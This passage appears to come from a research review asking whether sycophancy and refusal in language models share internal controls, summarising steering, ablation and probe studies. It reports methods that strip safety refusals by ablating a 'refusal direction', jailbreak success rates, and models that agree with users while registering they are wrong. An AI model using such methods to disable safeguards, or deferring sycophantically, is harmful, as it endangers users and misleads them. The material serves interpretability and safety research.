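In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models instead of steering them. Like Irpan and colleagues, they used consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore misleading cues. They trained separate copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B against sycophancy, jailbreaks and "frustration", the distressed language this model produces after a user repeatedly rejects its answers, then tested each copy on all three problems. The sycophancy score is relative to the original model, and lower is better in both columns.

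| Training target | Sycophancy score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.00 | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% |

Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that some of these failures share a structure, in which a confident but misleading context pushes the model to follow the wrong instruction. But the same training did not lower the attack success rate, so it is very unlikely to have reduced sycophancy through a shared control that shifts the model towards refusal.

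The results from the other two copies fit better with the view that the behaviours have separate controls. Training one copy against sycophancy almost eliminated it but barely changed jailbreak success. Training the other against frustration greatly increased jailbreak success but barely changed sycophancy. This is a double dissociation between sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues think the copy trained against frustration learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

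This evidence comes from one model, however, and the sycophancy training matched the model's internal activations with and without the cue, while the other two kinds of training matched its output. Sycophancy training may also have taught the model to ignore a user's opinion before that opinion could affect any shared control. If so, a shared control could still exist, and steering it directly would change both behaviours. Gautam and colleagues draw a conclusion closer to partial overlap: training transfers when two problems need the same correction, and can backfire when they need opposite ones.

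### Where the predictions differ

Steering experiments can test the views more directly, because they make different predictions about the same intervention.

| Intervention | Shared control | Separate controls | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase sycophancy | Refusal weakens | Refusal stays the same | Refusal weakens in some models and situations |
| Reduce sycophancy | Refusal strengthens | Refusal stays the same | Refusal strengthens mainly under social pressure |
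| Reduce refusal | Sycophancy rises | Sycophancy stays the same | Sycophancy rises in some models |
| Remove the refusal component from a sycophancy vector | The vector stops working | The vector works without the side effect | The side effect shrinks but may remain |

The disagreement between the views comes down to six questions:

1. Does refusal have a single control? If it has several, sycophancy could be linked to one of them and not to the rest.
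2. Does sycophancy have a single control? If agreement and praise are separate, one of them could affect refusal while the other does not.
3. Do jailbreaks work by switching off refusal? If some of them hide the harm instead, strengthening refusal may not stop them.
4. Does steering one behaviour change the others? This tests the predictions in the table directly.
5. Why does steering towards unrelated traits weaken refusal, and can researchers prevent it? If many kinds of vector have this side effect, finding it with a sycophancy vector is weak evidence of a special link.
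6. Does steering act through the process by which the model normally produces the behaviour? If it doesn't, separate control by steering may not carry over to training or to new prompts.

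## Whether refusal has a single control

The case for a shared control is strongest if refusal depends on one direction in the model's activations. Adding a sycophancy vector that points partly opposite to that direction would then weaken every kind of refusal, and the cosine similarity between the two would be a good predictor of how much.

### The evidence for one direction

Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in 13 chat models by ablating one direction, and caused it by adding the same direction. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1% and the share of safe answers from 97% to 15%.

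Ablation changed most scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by about a percentage point or less. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Llama 3 70B's score dropped from 61.8 to 59.5. Some of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. After ablation, Llama 3 8B stopped refusing harmful requests but could still repeat a refusal when a user asked it to, so ablation did more than block stock phrases.

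Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which does not rule out other directions that control refusal just as well. Their ablation tests covered only refusals of harmful requests, so models might refuse for other reasons, such as not knowing the answer, without using this direction. The name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. The direction might represent harm or danger, although there is evidence that models encode harmfulness separately.

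### Other directions that control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

This search found more precise refusal directions than the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the new one lowered it only to 51.4. Part of the difference-in-means direction therefore seems to affect something other than refusal. A sycophancy vector could overlap with that part without weakening refusal much.

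The search also found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which Wollschläger and colleagues call concept cones. A cone starts from a few basis directions b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another, and contains every direction that combines them in amounts of zero or more:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because the second vector includes a negative amount of b₂, which would counteract refusal.

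Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As they added dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions stopped at four.

Whether a cone is evidence against a single control depends on the intervention. Suppose that one unit direction, w, decides whether the model refuses. Adding a unit vector whose cosine with w is 0.5 moves the activation half as far along w as adding w itself, so doubling the strength has the same effect on refusal. Many directions could therefore cause refusal when added, even if the model used only w.

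Ablation has no strength to turn up. If an activation has a component s along w and nothing else, then ablating a direction whose cosine with w is c leaves a component of

s′ = s(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, this leaves 75% of the original component. The basis directions of a cone are perpendicular, so their values of c² cannot add up to more than 1, and five of them could remove at most 20% each on average. This calculation is rough because Wollschläger and colleagues ablated at every layer, which could compound small effects. Still, a single control explains why several perpendicular directions work under addition better than it explains why they work under ablation.

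Wollschläger and colleagues also found several directions that nearly met their standard of representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activity along the others unchanged. Each was less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together reduced refusal more than ablating the usual refusal direction did. Combining the usual directions from different layers did not have this effect, so the independent directions seem to capture different parts of the refusal process.

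But two directions can be independent of each other and still contribute to the same decision. Suppose a model adds two quantities and refuses when the total exceeds 5:

refusal score = a + b

If a harmful request has a = 4 and b = 3, the score a + b is 7 and the model refuses. Ablating a lowers the score to 3 and ablating b lowers it to 4. Both scores are too low for refusal, so either ablation stops it, and neither changes the other quantity. Ablating both lowers the score to 0, which would also stop refusals that started with a higher score. This matches the pattern in Gemma, even though the model makes only one decision.

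Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions for the same target answers, which may have limited the search. They generated those targets by steering with the usual refusal direction, so they could have missed a mechanism that produces a different kind of refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used another method and found that several dimensions control refusal in Qwen 3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It is still unclear how the sets of directions from different methods relate to one another.

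### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

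Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The test set had 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Under strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second, whichever direction the researchers added. The style of the refusals varied with the direction. When researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as human, the model reminded users that it is not human. When they added the direction for incomplete requests, it briefly expressed confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control over whether the model refuses and mainly differ in how it refuses.

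Directions are hard to tell apart when a model refuses almost everything, although Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left the two refusal rates at 50% and 47% and so had almost no effect.

Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused, for four of the 11 directions and for one direction computed from a mixture of all the types.

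| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 types | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is roughly an average of the other 11, so it may seem odd that it worked so much better than they did. A single shared control could explain this. Suppose each direction consists of a shared part along w and an unrelated part of its own, and that any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Each then has c² = 0.5 with w, so ablating it removes half of the refusal component. Averaging the 11 directions keeps the shared part, while the unrelated parts largely cancel:

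c² = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/11) ≈ 0.92

Ablating the average therefore leaves only about a twelfth of the component. If a model still refuses with half the component but not with a twelfth, only ablating the mixed direction will stop the refusals. On this explanation, refusal has a shared control that is hard to locate accurately from examples of only one type.

Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on incomplete, impossible and similar requests. This suggests that refusals of these other requests have additional causes. But the result is hard to reconcile with the table, where ablating the direction for harmful requests removed few refusals of any kind.

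Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the directions have in common. These are separately trained networks that break an activation down into many features, each active on few inputs. Some features were active across the different types of refusal, while others were specific to a particular style or subject. The researchers then reconstructed the directions using only the features associated with refusal, and the results were close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of largely the same features.

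The prompts for the 11 types came from four datasets with different topics and wording, which could have made the directions look less alike than they are. Most of the directions also shared one set of harmless prompts for comparison, which could have made them look more alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it should not reveal, such as a real person's private number. The other two are nearly identical to these, but the model can properly answer them.

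Son and colleagues report that, in six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. They also report that each direction has a cosine of 0.92 to 0.95 with the direction midway between them. The second result adds no further evidence because it follows from the first: √((1 + 0.70)/2) ≈ 0.92.

A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism common to both kinds of refusal first determines that the model will refuse, and that later layers specify the reason.

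### How many dimensions control requires

A researcher may not need many directions to control refusal, even though many refusal directions exist. Wang, Miehling and colleagues define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both cause and suppress it. Control should improve as researchers add dimensions up to that number and then level off. Refusal could have a steering dimensionality of one even if its directions form a cone, because any one of them may be enough.

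Wang and colleagues tested interventions on one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an intervention as successful only if the answer changed as intended and remained coherent. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five were not enough for what they call refusal in general contexts.

However, the two tests differed in more than the type of refusal. In the general case, the model often refused because it was instructed to refuse every request, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. Following such an instruction may well depend on broader mechanisms than refusing because of safety training does.

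The researchers also built the directions differently. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, before the model answered. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of finished answers. The general refusal directions may therefore represent that the model has just refused, rather than what made it refuse. If so, removing them might do little to prevent a refusal.

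In Llama, ablation did not suppress general refusal, whereas in Qwen it changed the answers but also made many of them incoherent. These failures don't show that general refusal has six or more controls, because fewer, better-chosen directions might work, or no small set might work at all.

Ablating the safety directions did little to stop models from refusing when instructed to. The model that Arditi and colleagues tested could also repeat a refusal after losing its refusal direction. The direction therefore controls a decision that safety training produces rather than the general ability to write a refusal.

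Refusals of harmless requests may be another special case. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the activations behind these refusals vary along more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful requests. But this doesn't mean that more dimensions are needed to control them. The activations might vary more simply because the harmless requests cover more varied subjects.

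### Models or their training data

Developers often train language models on similar refusals, so finding the same geometry in many models does not prove that it is inherent in language models. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusal occupies so few directions partly because refusals in the training data repeatedly start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

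The argument rests on how training changes a model. When the model learns the first word of an answer, the training signal at the last layer pushes the activation in this direction:

push = (vector for the correct word) − (average of the vectors for all words, weighted by the model's predictions)

If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same for every harmful request. The pushes then have a large part in common, and the model learns to shift its activations in a similar direction for all these requests. The pushes differ more if refusals begin in many ways.

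Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the first words of a set of refusals, it is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. If 80 of 100 refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the refusals are split equally among four first words, it is 4.

To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Depending on the copy, the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets compared the copies at the point in training where each refused about 60% of the questions. In copies with more varied openings, the activations for refused questions spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. The subject matter of the questions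 cannot explain this difference, because every copy had the same questions.

The wording of refusals does not fully account for the refusal direction. When Labunets simulated training updates on refusals to harmful requests, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction in a middle layer. The experiments used one small model that had already learned to refuse. The ablation tests removed only one direction, and varied refusal openings might offer less protection if several were removed.

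Evidence from base models, which have been trained only on general text, suggests that part of the refusal direction exists before chat training. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests, but not harmless ones, made the activations of four base models point along the refusal direction of the corresponding chat models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that base models refuse some harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models.

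Labunets found almost no effect from ablation in the OLMo base model, but that model already rarely refused, so ablation had little to remove. The findings are compatible if a model learns to represent something like harm from general text, and refusal training then links that representation to a particular way of answering.

Whether refusal has a single control may also depend on the training method. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests and measured how its activations changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the change was almost one-dimensional in the first ten layers, spread over more dimensions around layer 20 and narrowed to one again at the last layer. With a form of preference training, the number of dimensions kept rising through the last layer. One dominant direction predicted whether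 the model refused. Smaller directions responded to features such as role-play or a hypothetical setting, and strengthened or weakened activity along the dominant one.

The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the direction for Belarusian is close to the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverge substantially. The cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at the layer that worked best for English. But the Bashkir refusal signal peaked five to ten layers later, so part of the gap may come from comparing the two languages at a layer that suits only English.

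These results suggest that the single direction is partly a product of training. If the refusal direction partly encodes a tendency to begin with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", a sycophancy vector could point away from it simply because agreeable answers seldom begin that way. Researchers could check this by measuring the overlap between the two directions in models that learned to refuse with varied openings.

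### Many directions, one decision

The evidence can be reconciled if a model may have several grounds for refusing but still makes one decision. This would explain why the 11 directions of Joad and colleagues produced similar refusal rates, and why several independent directions can each reduce refusal. Pan and colleagues describe smaller directions that feed into a dominant one. Son and colleagues describe the opposite order, with a common commitment to refuse first and specific reasons later. Both could be right if the grounds for refusal converge on a decision and then separate again as the model words its answer.

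All refusals eventually have to produce similar words, so some convergence near the output is inevitable. Convergence is evidence of a shared decision only if it happens earlier. Son and colleagues found the greatest similarity a quarter to halfway through the model, which is early enough that it could be such evidence. But Labunets found that the choice of opening words also changes the geometry of the middle layers, so similar openings might produce even this early convergence.

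The evidence still favours a single control for refusing harmful requests, which researchers can operate through one direction even if the model has other routes to it. The evidence does not show that this control governs every kind of refusal, since models can still refuse when instructed to after researchers have ablated their safety directions.

If sycophancy acts on the shared decision to refuse, steering towards it should weaken refusals of harmful, unanswerable and incomplete requests. If it acts on only one of the grounds for refusal, such as the assessment of harm, refusals on other grounds should remain. Measuring only refusals of harmful requests cannot distinguish these possibilities.

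## Whether sycophancy has a single control

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, endorsing an opinion, flattering the user, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. If these have separate controls, a link between refusal and one of them may not hold for the others.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate these behaviours. They varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the model agreed with it, which gives four cases.

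| | The user's claim is true | The user's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

Praise can accompany any of the four. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. An answer key cannot establish whether praise is deserved, so the researchers made it plainly excessive. In their prompts, the user is a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, for whom a subtraction is too easy to merit being called brilliant.

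A model may repeat a false claim because it can't answer the question correctly, which isn't sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model could answer reliably without a user's opinion in the prompt. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct. The questions came from simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in.

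They then computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at every layer. In Qwen3 30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their cosine similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. From layer 30 they became moderately more similar again. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosine similarities below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

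Classifying answers with these vectors gave a matching result. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the vectors separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but misclassified 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic answers as genuine agreement. In the late layers, that number fell to 749.

A cosine near zero seems to suggest two unrelated mechanisms for agreement, but a single one could produce it too. Suppose an activation has one entry for agreement (1 if the model agrees, −1 if it disagrees) and one for the user's claim (1 if true, −1 if false). Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1). Each behaviour's vector is its own activation minus the average of the other three cases:

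sycophantic: (1, −1) − (−1/3, 1/3) = (4/3, −4/3)

genuine: (1, 1) − (−1/3, −1/3) = (4/3, 4/3)

These vectors are perpendicular, although both kinds of agreement share the same first entry. If the early layers contained only that entry, the two vectors would be identical there. The observed drop from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore occur simply because later layers also represent whether the user is right.

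### Steering agreement and praise separately

The steering experiments test the separation more directly. The table shows the effects Vennemeyer and colleagues measured, in percentage points, averaged across layers. The last column shows the share of layers that met their threshold for selective steering.

| Model | Target | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
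| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
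| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

Control was most selective in the larger Qwen model, where steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 16 times as much as any other. Llama's praise vector had the largest side effect in absolute terms, but Llama's vector for genuine agreement had a larger side effect relative to its intended effect.

Because of the starting rates on these easy questions, the evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than it appears from the figures. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is less affected by this problem, and the geometry supports that separation at every layer. Removing the praise directions from the activations also left both kinds of agreement as easy to detect as before.

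However, the praise test is artificial. The researchers made the model complete "you are" with a single adjective, and a classifier scored the result as negative, neutral or positive. This doesn't show how often the model would compliment users when it doesn't have to describe them. A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), reports that most sycophantic praise is about the quality of what users have produced, such as an argument or a decision, rather than the users themselves. Control over praise for what users produce is still largely untested.

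### Harder questions and longer conversations

In the harder test mentioned earlier, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3 30B on 2,451 questions about popular misconceptions, without checking whether the model knew the answers. The vector for sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3%, and genuine agreement from 6.2% to 6.0%. This is weak evidence that the vector is selective, because genuine agreement was so rare that it had little room to fall. If the vector had reduced both kinds by the same proportion, genuine agreement would have dropped to about 5.6%, only about nine answers fewer than observed.

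The vector for genuine agreement gives stronger evidence. It raised genuine agreement by nearly half, from 6.2% to 9.1%, but raised agreement with misinformation only from 49.8% to 50.7%. A general increase in agreement would probably have raised the second figure more, since half of the answers could still have changed. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem at least partly separable on hard questions too, although these effects were small and needed much stronger steering than the earlier ones.

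Another test used conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. The researchers built new vectors from these conversations and recorded the turn, from 0 to 5, at which the model first stopped challenging the user. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither vector affected praise.

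### Why a general sycophancy vector still works

If agreement and praise have separate controls, it may seem odd that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with a result by Nora Belrose, who showed that a difference-in-means vector overlaps with every linear representation of the concept that could fit the labels, even when the labels mix several things. If the sycophantic examples contain both agreement and flattery, the vector is roughly a sum:

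general vector = agreement part + praise part

Adding such a vector increases both behaviours, but that effect isn't evidence that they have a common control. A developer who subtracts the vector may therefore suppress a behaviour worth keeping.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of opposite claims, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The model had to answer as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed with the user. On seven topics it usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. To make the model less agreeable, Buchan computed the difference between its activations when disagreeing and when agreeing, and added that difference to its activations.

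Agreement on these topics fell by 89%, but agreement with correct factual claims, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. In prompts that didn't ask the model to act as a friend, the vector lowered agreement with correct claims from 100% to 70%, even at half the strength. A standard test would have missed the effect on correct claims, because it checks only whether the model stops endorsing false ones.

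Buchan found that sycophantic and genuine agreement had distinct activation patterns, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. The same happens in the simple grid above, where the average agreeing activation is (1, 0) and the average disagreeing one is (−1, 0). Their difference has a cosine of 0.71 with both the sycophantic and the genuine vector. A model can therefore represent the two kinds of agreement differently even when a vector built from all its agreements does not separate them.

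It remains unclear why answers about opinions changed so much more than answers about facts. Buchan suggests that the difference may arise while the model writes its answer, or lie in a few attention heads whose signals the residual stream dilutes. The model's agreement on opinions may also have been weaker to begin with. For example, if the model agrees whenever a score exceeds 0, steering that lowers the score by 3 would reverse an answer with a score of 2 but not one with a score of 8. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides may be a sign of such weak agreement. The result comes from only one model. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test whether its effect was selective.

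### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophantic agreement itself may have more than one control. Baez and colleagues compared how models give in to users on facts and on opinions. In one factual example, the user says that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, the assistant corrects this, and the user replies that the correction is wrong. In the opinion version, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant offers a more neutral view, and the user objects. The model counts as sycophantic if it then abandons its position.

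In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and were almost interchangeable. The factual vector could change the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 68 percentage points, and the opinion vector could change it by 64. The opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 80 points, and the factual vector by 82. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and much less of the effect transferred between the two kinds of sycophancy.

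Baez and colleagues ran a control that complicates the evidence from probes. A classifier given only the text of the responses scored 0.97 on factual cases in Gemma, close to the activation probe's 0.98. When Gemma gives in, it may use phrases so similar that a probe can detect the wording. This problem affects the steering results less, because the researchers judged whether the model's position changed.

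They also tested whether the distinction is useful in Llama. With one vector built from both kinds of examples, the lowest rates they could reach without too many unclear answers were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Part of this gain is expected because two strengths give more settings to choose from than one, but the improvement on opinions is large enough to make separate control worthwhile.

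Sycophancy might also divide by apparent motive. *Gotta Catch them all* used different role descriptions to make Gemma 2 agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A probe could tell the three kinds apart perfectly from layer 14 onward, although a language model that read the answers often confused them. The probe might have detected the different instructions rather than different kinds of agreement, but a probe still reached 96.7% accuracy when only the situation suggested the motive. The three kinds also had a strong common direction and used mostly the same attention heads. This suggests a common core with smaller differences, much as in Gemma 3.

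### Steering a few attention heads

The experiments described so far changed the residual stream. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy is easier to control at a particular kind of model component. They had Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answer questions and then expressed doubt about the answers. They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to incorrect ones.

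Researchers trained probes on the residual stream, on individual attention heads and on the MLPs, which process each token separately. In Gemma, a residual-stream probe detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along that probe's direction hardly changed the behaviour, but steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked better.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
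|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The result is clear in Llama, where steering the heads halved the sycophancy rate and beat every alternative. In Gemma, the improvement was only about six points. The benefit partly carried over to two other sets of questions, where the rate fell by about 1 to 8 points.

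The effective heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology. After steering, Gemma still said that the user was "absolutely correct to question me", but then repeated its correct answer about when Tyrannosaurus lived. Steering changed which answer the model gave but not its deferential tone, which suggests that these two parts of sycophancy can also be separated.

Vennemeyer, Baez and their colleagues steered sycophancy in the residual stream using differences in means. Genadi and colleagues failed to steer it there, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports a similar failure. Genadi and colleagues used probe directions, the ones that best classified the examples, and these may depend on features that accompany sycophancy without causing it. Their comparison shows that attention heads are a better place to apply probe directions,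 but does not establish that heads are the only place where sycophancy can be controlled.

### Persona vectors for doubt and scrutiny

Vectors built without reference to sycophancy can also reduce it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary sycophancy vector with persona vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, taken from an existing library. Each persona vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. The comparison used philosophical questions where the user first states an opinion.

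The main measure was the model's preference for the user's answer, measured as a difference in log-probabilities. On average, the three personas reduced this preference 68% as much as the ordinary vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen3 32B. In Gemma, the skeptic persona lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the ordinary vector's 8.9.

The persona vectors were nearly perpendicular to the ordinary sycophancy vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. In Gemma the similarities were zero or slightly positive, so adding a persona vector moved the activation, if anything, slightly towards sycophancy along the ordinary vector. The reduction in sycophancy must therefore have come from the part of the persona vector perpendicular to the ordinary one. Both interventions might still affect the same later computation, as Kelkar and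 colleagues note, so there are two ways to reduce sycophancy but not necessarily two separate controls.

The evidence from Qwen is weaker than the 98% suggests. On average, random vectors of the same strength produced more than a third of the ordinary vector's effect, and their results varied widely. The judge vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the ordinary vector.

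Personas also do not fall on a simple scale from critical to agreeable, and a persona's name does not reliably predict how its vector will affect sycophancy. Steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably increase sycophancy. In Gemma, the judge vector was more similar to the peacekeeper vector than to the skeptic vector. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, whereas in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it.

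Reducing agreement did not seem to make Qwen less accurate. In a small test, it still gave the correct answer for all 16 factual claims when steered with the skeptic, judge or ordinary sycophancy vector. Reducing sycophancy therefore does not always reduce accuracy, as it did with Buchan's vector.

### A circuit shared with lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy is closely connected to how a model handles false statements. In 12 open models from five companies, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts in which a user proposes a wrong answer and prompts in which the user proposes the right one. Pandey also ranked the heads by how much their output differed between false and true statements, with no user opinion involved.

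The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their highest-ranked heads, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, they shared 13 of the top 15, compared with about one expected by chance. Many of the same heads also responded to prompts instructing the model to lie. Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements only changed from 69% to 70%.

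Pandey concludes that these models register that the user is wrong and agree anyway. The evidence that they register the error is good, but the two rankings of heads were likely to overlap somewhat anyway, because both contrast something false with something true before the model has answered. The rankings therefore identify heads that respond to errors, which may not be the heads that make the model defer. Gemma became more sycophantic when these heads were silenced, which fits this reading. The reading also explains why Genadi and colleagues, who compared answers in which the model gave in with answers in which it didn't, found little similarity between their sycophancy directions and directions for truthfulness (an average cosine of −0.22). Pandey instead attributes the disagreement to differences in prompt format.

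The causal results also vary between models. Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3 8B reduced sycophantic agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads, possibly because large models have backup routes. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu failed to find a small sycophancy circuit, which casts some doubt on whether one exists.

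Factual and opinion sycophancy can share components without sharing a direction. When users expressed opinions on matters with no correct answer, many of the same heads were active as in factual sycophancy, but they wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction, with cosines below 0.14. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to version 3.3, sycophancy dropped from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap between the two sets of heads changed little, from 57 to 51 of 72. The update seems to have changed how the model acts on an error signal it already had.

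### What this means for refusal

None of these experiments measured refusal of harmful requests, so they do not show that any kind of sycophancy is separate from refusal.

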